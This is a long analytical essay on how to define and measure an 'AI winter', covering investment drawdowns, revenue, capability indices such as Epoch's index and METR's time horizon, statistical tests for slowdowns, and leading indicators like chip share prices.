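Epoch AI collects estimates of AI developers' revenue from company statements and press reports. In early 2026 OpenAI was earning about $25 billion a year and Anthropic about $19 billion, according to Stanford HAI, which advises treating the estimates as directional rather than precise. The figures are annualised, meaning that revenue from a short period, often a month, is scaled up to a year. They arrive irregularly, and a private company can stop announcing them when business is bad. The series also misses AI revenue inside larger companies such as Google and Microsoft. Revenue from listed companies is a better basis for a forecasting question because they have to publish accounts.

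Revenue measures what customers pay, not investment, so it is useful as a second condition. If investment halves while revenue keeps growing, companies have probably built too much too soon. If both fall, customers are losing interest too. Several existing bets, examined in a later section, use revenue thresholds for this or similar reasons.

Revenue can still give a false signal in either direction. A price war could reduce it even as usage rises sharply. Startups that spend venture capital on AI services also add to developers' revenue, and some of that revenue would disappear along with the venture capital.

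### Government research money

Governments publish budgets every year, but AI rarely has its own budget line, so somebody has to decide which programmes count. DARPA's budgets in the 1990s showed how easily AI work can move between programmes. Investment databases also miss some of the state money that reaches companies. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, which Quid's figures leave out. That estimate is a single total for 24 years, so it can't show whether spending fell in any one year.

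Announced funding is a poor measure of AI investment. In 2025 China announced a $138 billion state fund for AI and other technologies, but the total doesn't show how much will go to AI or when.

Government funding was central to the earlier winters, and it can still move separately from private investment. IEEE Spectrum reported that the US government increased its AI spending in 2022, when private investment fell. Government spending is a sensible measure for basic research in universities, but it would be a poor measure of the present boom, which companies are paying for. None of the series above that cover the present boom goes back to the 1980s.

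### Drawdowns and the 50% definition

Most proposed definitions of an investment winter use a drawdown, the percentage fall from the highest earlier value. If I(t) is investment in year t, and M(t) is the highest yearly figure up to and including that year, the drawdown is

D(t) = [M(t) − I(t)] / M(t).

The drawdown, or fall from the previous peak, can be much larger than the latest yearly change. Private AI investment fell by 8% in 2023, but because it had also fallen in 2022, it was 28% below its 2021 level.

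Yearly totals are also slow to show a sudden fall. Suppose a company spends $100 million a quarter, then halves its spending in the middle of year 2 and keeps it at that level. It spends $400 million in year 1, $300 million in year 2 and $200 million in year 3. The drawdown is 25% in year 2 and reaches 50% only in year 3, which ends eighteen months after the cut.

The best-known definition of this kind comes from Erich Grunewald's *The Prospect of an AI Winter* (2023), a response to William Eden's prediction of a winter. Grunewald defined a winter as a fall of at least 50% in annual global AI investment, and gave it a 5% chance by 2030. The definition has a clear threshold and requires spending itself to fall.

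Grunewald's definition names no data series, so how close a year comes to counting as a winter can depend on the source. In a footnote to the essay, Grunewald wrote that corporate AI investment seemed to have fallen by 49% from 2014 to 2015, which would have been one percentage point short of a winter. The AI Index reports of 2023 and 2026 both show it rising by a third in that year, from $19.0 billion to $25.4 billion.

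His other comparisons were a 24% fall in solar investment between 2011 and 2013 and a 48% fall in private investment in cryptocurrency companies between 2018 and 2019. Neither meets the 50% threshold. They suggest that he meant a fall from the peak, over one year or several, but the definition should state this.

The main objection in the comments was that investment can collapse without a winter. One commenter thought the bursting of the dot-com bubble would have met the definition, although internet use kept growing afterwards. The same commenter put the chance of such a fall in AI investment above 30%, but expected people to think that calling it a winter was unfair. Another thought the chance was much higher, because a recession could cut AI spending while development continued almost as before. Grunewald accepted the point and explained that he had deliberately chosen a permissive definition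 to show that a winter was unlikely even on terms favourable to Eden.

A third commenter suggested that a transformative AI system built before 2030 could cause enough disruption to halve AI funding. Under a definition based only on spending, that would also count as a winter.

A question can compare funding for AI startups with funding for all startups. This is easier than excluding falls "caused by a recession", which would require an arbiter to decide what caused the fall. If both totals halve, AI's share stays the same, and the fall is little evidence about AI in particular. If AI's share also drops sharply, investors are turning away from AI. A general collapse could still close AI laboratories without lowering AI's share, but the comparison is a better guide to confidence in AI than the dollar total alone.

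### The fall of 2022 and 2023

Private AI investment has fallen at least once since Quid's series began in 2013, but few people called the fall an AI winter. The table shows figures from the 2026 edition of the AI Index, in billions of dollars.

| Series | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Drawdown in 2022 | Drawdown in 2023 | Passed its 2021 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment | 145.4 | 113.0 | 104.3 | 22.3% | 28.2% | 2024 |
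| Mergers and acquisitions | 175.4 | 121.4 | 82.3 | 30.8% | 53.1% | 2025 |
| All corporate investment | 360.7 | 253.3 | 201.0 | 29.8% | 44.3% | 2025 |

Under any definition that sets the threshold at a 20% fall in investment, 2022 would count as an AI winter. Yet when the first fall appeared, Katrina Ligett, a member of the AI Index's steering committee, described "a time of enormous excitement – even hype" in Stanford HAI's *2023 AI Index* (2023). A year later, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) reported a second fall. Gizmodo (2024) called the second fall surprising because many people regarded 2023 as a time of peak hype.

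Even with a 30% threshold, whether 2022 qualifies depends on which edition is used. Corporate investment fell by 31.3% that year according to the 2023 edition, but by 29.8% according to the 2026 edition. The 2023 edition attributes such restatements to Quid's widening coverage.

A test based on the depth of a fall could have wrongly identified a winter during a boom. Requiring the fall to last two years would not have prevented this, since private investment fell two years in a row. Requiring it to affect more than one country would not have prevented it either. Computing's *AI investment falls for first time in a decade* (2023) reported falls in 2022 of 35.5% in the United States and 41.3% in China.

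Grunewald published his 5% estimate in March 2023. By the end of that year, the broadest AI Index series was 44% below its peak, and the mergers series had already fallen by more than his 50% threshold. A question that applied his definition to mergers would have resolved yes within a year. The 50% threshold gives a sensible answer for this episode only if the question uses private investment or the corporate total, and the corporate total came close to crossing it.

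The makeup of the totals is part of the explanation. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, noted that most of the fall came from fewer mergers, and that investment in generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, rose almost ninefold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. Excluding generative AI, private AI investment fell roughly 28% that year, compared with 8% overall, so founders of other AI companies may well have felt that they were in a winter.

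Ray Perrault, who helped lead the AI Index, told IEEE Spectrum that startup funding had dropped overall in 2022, but his group had not worked out whether AI startups did better or worse than the rest. Without that comparison, the 2022 figures can't separate a loss of faith in AI from a general shortage of venture capital.

### Would half of $730 billion be a winter?

The same percentage fall has very different consequences after a boom as steep as the present one. Suppose that the four cloud companies spend $730 billion in 2026, the middle of their guidance, and that this proves to be the peak. A 50% drawdown would leave

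$730 billion × (1 − 0.50) = $365 billion,

which is about one and a half times their 2024 total of $250 billion. Fitzgerald thinks that they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. In that case, a 50% fall would leave spending at twice the 2024 level.

| Drawdown | Left from a $730 billion peak | Multiple of 2024 | Left from a $1 trillion peak | Multiple of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $511 billion | 2.0 | $700 billion | 2.8 |
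| 50% | $365 billion | 1.5 | $500 billion | 2.0 |
| 66% | $248 billion | 1.0 | $340 billion | 1.4 |
| 75% | $183 billion | 0.7 | $250 billion | 1.0 |

A drop to $365 billion would do a lot of harm. Chipmakers and builders have expanded to meet orders at the higher rate, and many would lose half their business from these customers. Investors who lent against future growth might not be repaid. People in those industries would have good reason to call it a winter.

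The computing power available for AI would probably keep growing, though. Google told investors that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. If the other companies are similar, $365 billion would buy about $237 billion of new equipment. The equipment wearing out in 2027 would date from around 2021, when the companies spent less than they did in 2024. Even if they had spent as much as in 2024, only about $163 billion of equipment would need replacing. If spending stayed at $365 billion a year, the stock of equipment, measured at cost, would not start to shrink until the early 2030s, when the equipment bought during the boom wore out.

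A single year at half the peak would be an investment bust, but calling it an AI winter would stretch the term. The term would fit better if spending stayed low for several years or fell below its level before the steepest part of the boom. A question writer could, for example, require a 50% drawdown that also takes spending below its level three years before the peak. If spending peaked in 2026, it would have to fall below the 2023 total, a drawdown of more than 66%. But a definition this demanding could miss a slump that did lasting damage to the industry.

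Private investment gives a similar result. Half of the 2025 total would be $172 billion, more than in any year before 2025.

### Adjusting for prices

Spending can fall because companies buy less or because what they buy becomes cheaper. If P is the price now as a multiple of the price at the peak, then

adjusted fall = 1 − (1 − fall in dollars) / P.

In the invented example below, spending in dollars has fallen by 40% over three years.

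| What happened to prices | P | Adjusted change |
|---|---|---|
| General inflation of 3% a year | 1.09 | 45% fall |
| Dearer memory chips raise the cost of equipment by a quarter | 1.25 | 52% fall |
| The cost of a given amount of computing halves | 0.5 | 20% rise |

With a threshold of 50%, only the second adjustment results in a winter, and the third shows investment growing rather than falling. Each adjustment measures something different. Our World in Data explains that adjusting AI investment for general inflation shows how large it is relative to what else the money could have bought. It doesn't show how many chips the money bought.

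Falling computing costs matter most over long periods. Grunewald cites an estimate by Hobbhahn and Besiroglu that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. If that rate continued, a company could halve its chip spending over 2.1 years and still buy as much computing each year as before. During a shortage of memory chips, by contrast, companies might spend record amounts and get less computing, and a dollar series would not show the decline.

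Economists can adjust output for price changes because statistical agencies publish price indexes for it. AI computing has no equally settled index, and chip quality changes so fast that people would dispute any index. Unadjusted dollars are therefore safer for most bets, provided the question is clearly about spending. A ten-year question could adjust for general inflation using a named consumer price index, which would at least keep inflation from hiding a fall.

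### Spending that continues after confidence has gone

Companies order chips, power and buildings years ahead. At the end of September 2026, Google had purchase commitments of $924 billion, plus $152 billion in leases that had not yet started and other obligations. Together these are more than five times its planned capital expenditure for 2026. They cover energy and inventory as well as computing equipment, and the totals don't show how much Google could cancel or delay.

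Other companies have also committed money to the AI boom. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer. OpenAI has signed a five-year, $300 billion contract to rent computing power from Oracle starting in 2027, or $60 billion a year if the payments are even.

Capital expenditure is likely to lag confidence in AI. If executives lost faith in early 2028 and signed nothing new, but existing orders kept their spending high for another eighteen months, the first yearly total to show a large fall would be for 2030. A question about spending up to the end of 2029 could then resolve "no" even though the retreat had begun almost two years earlier. New commitments should fall sooner, but companies report the total outstanding, which also falls when they pay for what they have already ordered.

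How long the companies could keep spending after confidence in AI falls depends partly on their cash. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital expenditure, fell by 70% over the past year, to $62.4 billion. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. If that continues, they will have to draw on savings, borrow or raise money from shareholders to meet their commitments. Lenders who had lost confidence could then force them to cut spending sooner than we would expect from their contracts.

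## Measuring a slowdown in AI capabilities and research

Unlike spending on AI, the record score on a fixed test can't fall, even when new models disappoint. A winter in capabilities therefore has to be defined as a slowdown in growth. Question writers have to choose a measure of progress, a normal rate, and how far below that rate progress must fall to count as a winter.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

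A single benchmark doesn't last long enough to show a trend. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models get nearly everything right and further progress hardly shows. Epoch AI says its Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale. When the same models have been tested on two benchmarks, their results show which benchmark is harder. Epoch AI can then compare an old model tested only on the easier benchmark with a new model tested only on the harder one.

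The method resembles the one that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index of a similar kind:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the results together, then sets the scale using the two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

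In November 2026 Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In September, Epoch AI had estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the five-point gain equals roughly four months of progress.

### METR's time horizon

An index value has no units, so few people could say what a rise of 14 points means. METR's time horizon is easier to interpret because it is a length of time. METR calculates it in four steps.

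1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or a time from its own checks of the task.
2. Each AI system attempts every task six times.
3. For each system, METR fits the curve log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t), where p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person.
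4. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, which is 2^(α/β).

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR estimated its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These figures imply a β of about 0.56, so each doubling of a task's length cut GPT-5's odds of success by about 43%. It would have succeeded on a nine-hour task about a quarter of the time.

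The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the system can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI systems usually finish tasks several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't mean that a system has an even chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third.

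*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached a horizon of 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the horizon had been about one hour.

The doubling time is a safer basis for a forecast than the horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for failed attempts and for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested bias could change the doubling time too. If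 METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people, their times would understate the difficulty of those tasks.

### Drastic by growth, rapid by level

A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months doubles 12 / 3.6 = 3.33 times a year, so it grows by a factor of 2^3.33, or about 10. The table shows how a horizon that starts at 27 hours would grow at slower rates.

| Doubling time | Doublings a year | Growth in one year | Horizon a year later |
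|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 3.3 | 10-fold | 272 hours |
| 7 months | 1.7 | 3.3-fold | 89 hours |
| 12 months | 1 | 2-fold | 54 hours |
| 24 months | 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 38 hours |

If the length of tasks that AI models can complete slowed to doubling once a year, its growth rate would fall by 70%, to well below the rate METR measured for 2019 to 2025, when it doubled every seven months. Researchers at AI companies would probably regard that as a crisis. But within a year the best models would still go from completing tasks that take a person about three and a half working days to completing tasks that take almost seven, and a customer who saw that improvement would find it absurd to call the period a "winter".

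A threshold set relative to the recent rate, such as half as many doublings as in the past two years, would count this as a winter, while an absolute threshold, such as less than one doubling in two years, would not. The relative threshold suits an investor whose plans assume the current pace will continue, but the absolute one is closer to what most people mean by a winter.

### Two tests for a slowdown

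The simplest test compares two slopes. An analyst fits one straight line to the scores from an earlier period and another to recent scores, using the index itself or the logarithm of the time horizon. If the slopes are b₁ and b₂, and their standard errors are s₁ and s₂, the slowdown is larger than chance would usually produce when

b₁ − b₂ > 1.96 × √(s₁² + s₂²).

Each standard error depends on how far the scores scatter around the line (σ) and how widely their dates (t) spread around the average date (t̄):

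s = σ / √Σ(t − t̄)²

If models keep arriving at the same rate, a window twice as long cuts the standard error to about a third.

The slope test needs a date at which to divide the data, chosen before anyone has seen the scores. A structural-break test looks for the date itself. It fits

score = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ),

in which the slope changes by c at date τ, and tries every plausible τ. Some date will nearly always look like a turning point by luck, so the test needs a stricter threshold than 1.96 standard errors. The example below uses 3.

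Suppose we have two years of data from before the slowdown, a model sets a new record every two months, and records typically lie half a doubling above or below the line. Growth starts at 3.3 doublings a year.

| Growth slows to | Slope test needs | Break test needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling a year | 8 months | 10 months |
| 2.2 doublings a year | 14 months | 22 months |

Even with this much data, either test would miss a real slowdown between a third and a half of the time. METR's schedule adds delay, because an evaluation takes at least a week or two and METR skips some models. Statistical tests can therefore barely resolve a question about whether progress will slow by a third before the end of next year. A fixed rule, such as a gain of less than 7 index points in 12 months, would resolve it on time but would sometimes count noise as a winter.

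Both tests also have trouble with a complete stall. When no model breaks the record, the list of record-breaking models gets no new entries, so the line through them keeps the same slope. One of Epoch AI's ways of preparing the data solves this by carrying the best score forward each day, so a stall appears as a flat line.

Whether progress appears to have slowed can depend on which earlier period is used for comparison. METR's January 2026 estimate of the doubling time, mentioned earlier, was 131 days for the period since 2023, but METR (2026) found 89 days for the period since 2024. November's estimate of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, would suggest that progress had sped up by a fifth compared with the first figure, or slowed by a fifth compared with the second. Neither conclusion would be justified, because the uncertainty around the first figure runs from 107 to 161 days, which includes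 the November value, and METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

Epoch AI has run the most careful test of this kind, though it looked for an acceleration. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later results, mainly up to six months ahead. Progress had sped up on three measures: the Capabilities Index, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Two separate lines described each of these best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, and one for the rest. Reasoning models brought a single jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

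The fourth measure, a set of programming problems called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It allows five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent training on these conditions. But it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a change in trend reliably. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, so a slowdown in all three might be confined to those fields.

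A jump in the index can also cause a false alarm a year later. If the index normally gains 14 points a year but gains 21 in one year because of a new method, the return to 14 the next year looks like a slowdown of a third.

### How the scale can create or hide a slowdown

If the time horizon rose by 27 hours a year, from 27 hours to 54, then 81, then 108, its growth would be steady in hours but would slow from 1 doubling a year to 0.58 and then 0.42. A question about the time horizon therefore has to state whether it measures growth in hours or in doublings.

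Growth in a percentage score can slow even when the underlying ability improves at a constant rate. In the invented example below, ability rises by one unit every year, and the score follows the formula given earlier with a = 1 and b = 0.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Score | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |
| Gain in points | – | 23 | 15 | 7 | 3 |

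The yearly gain shrinks from 23 points to 3 even though the model keeps improving at the same rate. If a winter were defined by gains on a single benchmark, the definition would be certain to be met within a few years, even without a slowdown.

The time horizon has a subtler problem of the same kind, because METR's curve treats every doubling of human time as an equal step in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They found that among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Even if ability had improved at a constant rate, an exactly measured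 horizon would have risen quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range and then slowed down.

METR's published horizons are less distorted than this suggests. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, and after rescaling, their results were almost identical to METR's. The published horizons seem to have tracked ability well, perhaps better than they tracked time. This may not continue with longer tasks, which could include another easy stretch or an unusually hard one.

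### When the tests run out

By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and it had timed people on 5 of those. The November update added longer tasks, but the problem will return. Two more years of tenfold growth would bring the horizon to about 2,700 hours, or well over a year of full-time work. METR could not time anyone on such a task before newer models had replaced the ones being tested.

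A test can also stop being informative before models reach the top score. In August 2025 a commenter in tdo's thread argued that progress was already behind schedule, because the best score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench was 75% and the forecast *AI 2027* had predicted 85% by the end of the month. Six months later OpenAI said that the version in common use, SWE-bench Verified, was no longer informative. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, models had seen some of its problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A forecast question that relied on that score would have measured flaws in the test as well as in the models.

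Automatic scoring excludes much of what people do at work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's newer tests, which require judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index.

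Progress on such work might slow while benchmark scores kept climbing. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the two already differ greatly. He converted index scores into a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own internal research tasks, which is therefore about 12 minutes. He adds that the internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the published charts would predict.

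The ratio of 133 depends on Naam's conversion, since METR did not measure the 26.7 hours directly. Based on the calculation above, four months is also too short to establish a change in slope. But a gap that large is hard to explain by the conversion alone, so a question about capabilities should specify whether it covers benchmark tasks or real work.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

METR's published time horizons cover public models, but companies also have stronger, unreleased ones. If companies started holding each new model back six months longer than before, the public record would stay flat for six months and then start rising again. At the present pace, that delay would hide a threefold improvement. A deliberate pause in development would look the same from outside, at least at first.

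Outsiders can't easily check what is happening inside a company. METR examined unreleased models and other internal evidence at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Even the report's published chart can be read in different ways. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws it with different selections of models, including one with public models only, and concludes that Anthropic's Mythos models probably brought both a jump and a slope about 1.6 times as steep as before, but other lines could be drawn through the same points.

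Public models are the only workable choice for a forecast, because two people with the same records can agree on the models' scores. The question's title should include the words "public models", since a change in release policy could determine how the question resolves.

Companies can also raise scores by spending more on each answer. Claude Fable 5.2 leads another composite, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with a score of 65. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the model took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task and produced almost four times as much text as the median system. Those figures don't show how it would have scored on a smaller budget. But if rising budgets explain part of the recent trend, it could flatten when customers refuse to pay more, even if the models keep improving. A question writer could limit the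 cost per task, but cheaper computing would then raise scores without any change in the models.

### The plateau after GPT-5

GPT-5 disappointed many people who had expected a large improvement. In autumn 2025, the University of Cambridge blog post *Is there an AI Winter coming?* described a rapid increase in stories about AI bubbles and even an AI winter. It attributed the change of mood to GPT-5 and to an MIT study claiming that 95% of organisations saw no measurable return from AI.

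The measurements available at the time did not show a plateau. GPT-5's time horizon was 49% longer than that of o3, an earlier OpenAI model that METR had added to its chart 112 days before. This implies a doubling time of 195 days, close to the long-run rate. When METR re-estimated both models in January 2026, the implied doubling time fell to 136 days. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. He thought progress had been somewhat faster than before, but without the very large jumps some people had considered possible.

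Later results are even stronger evidence against a plateau. GPT-5 scored 150 on the Capabilities Index, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 fifteen months later, a gain of about 19 points a year. A sceptic who bet in August 2025 that the index would grow at less than half its usual 14 points a year until November 2026 would have lost, because the index rose 24 points and the bet required a rise of less than 9.

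Some of the disappointed forecasters were right that GPT-5 was behind the *AI 2027* schedule on SWE-bench, but *AI 2027* had predicted faster progress than the existing trend. Falling short of an ambitious forecast doesn't mean that progress has slowed, so anyone scoring past claims of a plateau has to distinguish the two. Many such claims can't be scored at all because they include neither a measure nor a date.

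### Counting research papers

The number of research papers published in a year is easy to count and, unlike a record score, can fall. The RAND Forecasting Initiative (2021) asked how many AI papers would appear on the preprint site arXiv in the second half of 2021. A paper counted if it carried any of five subject labels: artificial intelligence, computer vision, computation and language, machine learning, or robotics. The organisers saved a copy of the data when they published the question, in case the supplier later revised it.

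The question resolved without dispute on 4 January 2022, four days after the period ended. The answer was "less than 26,000", which the crowd had given a 1% chance. Forecasters had done far better on an earlier version covering July to September 2020, when their average forecast was 10,793 papers and the outcome was 10,808. Twice that outcome is about 21,600, so even the lowest bracket for 2021 allowed for 20% growth, but the crowd had expected much more.

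AI has since made papers much easier to write, which weakens the link between the number of papers and the amount of research. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its two previous editions. In November 2026, its public list for 2027 had 1,665, although the organisers had limited each author to five. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee warned that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

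STOC covers theory rather than AI, and part of the increase may reflect real discoveries that AI helped to make. But if each researcher writes twice as many papers, half the researchers could leave a field without the number of papers falling. Counting distinct authors would be a better test of whether people were leaving. This is possible for STOC because its new rules make submissions public, with their authors' names.

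### A winter defined by mathematical limits

*The Mathematics of AI Winters* describes its "winter regime" at the start as one in which at least two of three technical constraints bind. Whether they bind depends on the amount of data, the amount of computing and a target error. The paper does not use scores or counts.

The paper's simplest example is the perceptron, an early neural network that separates two categories with a straight line. Given two inputs that are each 0 or 1, it can't learn to answer "yes" exactly when they differ. It gets at least one of the four cases wrong, an error rate of at least 25%. The constraint on what the method can represent therefore binds if the target error is 10%, but not if it is 30%. The definition sets no thresholds, so two people could choose different targets and disagree about whether the same method was in a winter.

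Today's neural networks are open to a similar dispute. The paper treats neither training nor generalisation as a binding constraint now, because in practice training succeeds and the models generalise. But it also notes that training remains intractable in the worst case and that the classical guarantees about generalisation are often too loose to be useful for large models. A strict reader might therefore conclude that both constraints bind now, in the middle of a boom.

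The definition also can't date the start of a winter. The perceptron had the same limit when Frank Rosenblatt introduced it in 1958 as when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their critique in 1969. The paper treats such limits as necessary but not sufficient for a winter. Knowing about them could help a forecaster judge how vulnerable a method is, but settling a bet would still require measuring progress or investment.

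## Share prices, surveys and other early warnings

Spending on AI could stay high for a year or more after executives lost faith in it, but share prices can fall the same day, so they are a natural leading indicator. In 2026, American chip shares lost more than a third of their value in under six months. How much that should worry a forecaster depends on how reliable such warnings usually are.

### How economists choose and score a leading indicator

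In 1938 Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns searched nearly 500 American data series for signs of economic recovery and kept 21. Economists still choose such series by much the same criteria: a reason to expect the series to move before the economy does, a consistent record over many cycles, quick publication and small revisions. They need a reason as well as a record because, among 500 series, some will have led past recessions by luck.

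Scoring an indicator requires a threshold and a window. If a recession starts within the window after a signal, the signal is a hit. If none does, it is a false alarm, and a recession with no signal before it is a miss. Two fractions summarise the record:

hit rate = hits / (hits + misses)

false-alarm share = false alarms / (hits + false alarms)

The lead time is the gap between the signal and the start of the recession. The prediction window has to be fairly short, because a prediction of a recession within ten years will nearly always be right.

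Large falls in share prices are an imperfect sign of recession. Between 1957 and 2022 the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, fell at least 20% from a record close 11 times. Seven of those falls accompanied a recession, and four (1962, 1966, 1987 and 2022) did not. The United States had ten recessions in that period, and three of them (1960, 1980 and 1990) came without a 20% fall. If we count any fall that accompanied a recession as a hit, the hit rate is 7/10, or 70%, and the false-alarm share is 4/11, or 36%.

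The lead times are much worse. In all seven cases, the index's fall reached 20% in or after the month the economy peaked. In 2008 this happened in July, seven months after the peak. Share prices usually start falling before the economy does, but by the time they have fallen 20%, the recession has normally begun. A 10% threshold would give earlier warnings but also many more false ones.

### The false alarms of 2022 to 2024

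The yield curve had a better record of predicting recessions. It compares interest rates on long-term and short-term government debt. Long-term rates are usually higher, but when investors expect a recession, they also expect the central bank to cut rates, which pulls long-term rates down, sometimes below short-term ones. In the US, the ten-year rate had fallen below the three-month rate before every recession since the late 1960s, typically about 8 to 17 months ahead. The one clear false alarm was in 1966, when the economy slowed but didn't enter a recession.

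Arturo Estrella and Frederic Mishkin used the gap to estimate the probability of a recession a year later. In their 1996 estimates, a gap of zero meant a chance of about 25%, and the chance reached 50% when short-term rates were 0.82 percentage points above long-term ones. Short-term rates rose above long-term ones in late 2022 and stayed there for about two years. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which publishes a similar calculation, put the chance of a recession in May 2024 at about 70%, but no recession followed.

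The Conference Board, a business research group, compiles the US leading index discussed earlier. Its components include factory orders, building permits, share prices and an interest-rate gap. The index fell almost every month from spring 2022 to early 2024. In late 2022 the Conference Board forecast that a recession would start around the beginning of 2023. It later postponed the date, then withdrew the recession signal in February 2024.

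The leading index, share prices and the yield curve were largely one warning in 2022, so a forecaster who counted them as three overstated the evidence. The index includes both share prices and a version of the yield curve, and all three responded to the same rapid rise in interest rates.

### Six candidates for AI

No agency publishes a leading index for AI, but forecasters watch several series that should turn early.

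| Series | Why it should turn early | Track record |
|---|---|---|
| AI and chip share prices | Traders can sell on the first sign of a retreat | Chip shares almost halved in 2022, and a boom followed |
| Rental prices for AI chips | A company that needs less computing can stop renting long before it can cancel a building | A few years of prices, with one false alarm |
| Company spending guidance | Executives announce plans up to a year ahead | No published score |
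| Debt costs | Lenders who doubt repayment charge more or refuse | Good for recessions, none for AI winters |
| Investor surveys | Fund managers report doubts before companies change their plans | Decades of data on share prices, none on AI winters |
| Job postings | Employers stop hiring before they close projects | Good for recessions until 2024, none for AI winters |

None of the six has a tested record on AI winters, because there have been too few winters to test them on.

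Each series can also mislead in its own way. Between 2023 and late 2024, spending on data centres rose sharply, but the hourly rent for Nvidia's H100 chip fell by more than half because supply caught up and newer chips were on the way. Companies can lower their guidance because suppliers are late, as Microsoft did in October 2026. Job postings might fall because AI works well enough that companies need fewer programmers.

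Debt costs are the early warning with the best evidence from other fields. In 2012 Simon Gilchrist and Egon Zakrajšek showed that the extra interest investors demand on corporate bonds, beyond what expected defaults explain, helps predict downturns. AI companies now borrow enough for this to matter. On 8 June 2026 *AI Is Slowing Down* (Zitron 2026) cited a Financial Times report that banks feared they might "choke" on data-centre debt. Zitron estimated that lenders were issuing barely $250 billion of this debt a year and that planned construction would require $500 billion to $1 trillion. He also repeated the economist Paul Kedrosky's view that Google's $85 billion share sale showed debt was getting harder to obtain.

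Chip shares peaked two weeks later, so Google was selling shares close to the top of the market. Any company would like to sell then, which makes the sale weak evidence about debt. By October the worry had spread. Jacobin's *Wall Street Is Getting Very Nervous About AI* (2026) described investors, bond traders and insurers moving to protect themselves against a bust.

### Chip shares from June to December 2026

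The PHLX Semiconductor Index (SOX), which covers 30 chip companies, more than doubled from 7,083 at the end of 2025 to a record close of 14,635 on 22 June 2026. The table tracks the index from that date, using closing levels from Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (2026), EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026) and other reports.

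| Date | Close | Below the June record |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June | 14,635 | – |
| 6 October | 13,218 | 9.7% |
| 16 October | 11,137 | 23.9% |
| 30 October | 10,689 | 27.0% |
| 20 November | 8,409 | 42.5% |
| 30 November | 9,439 | 35.5% |
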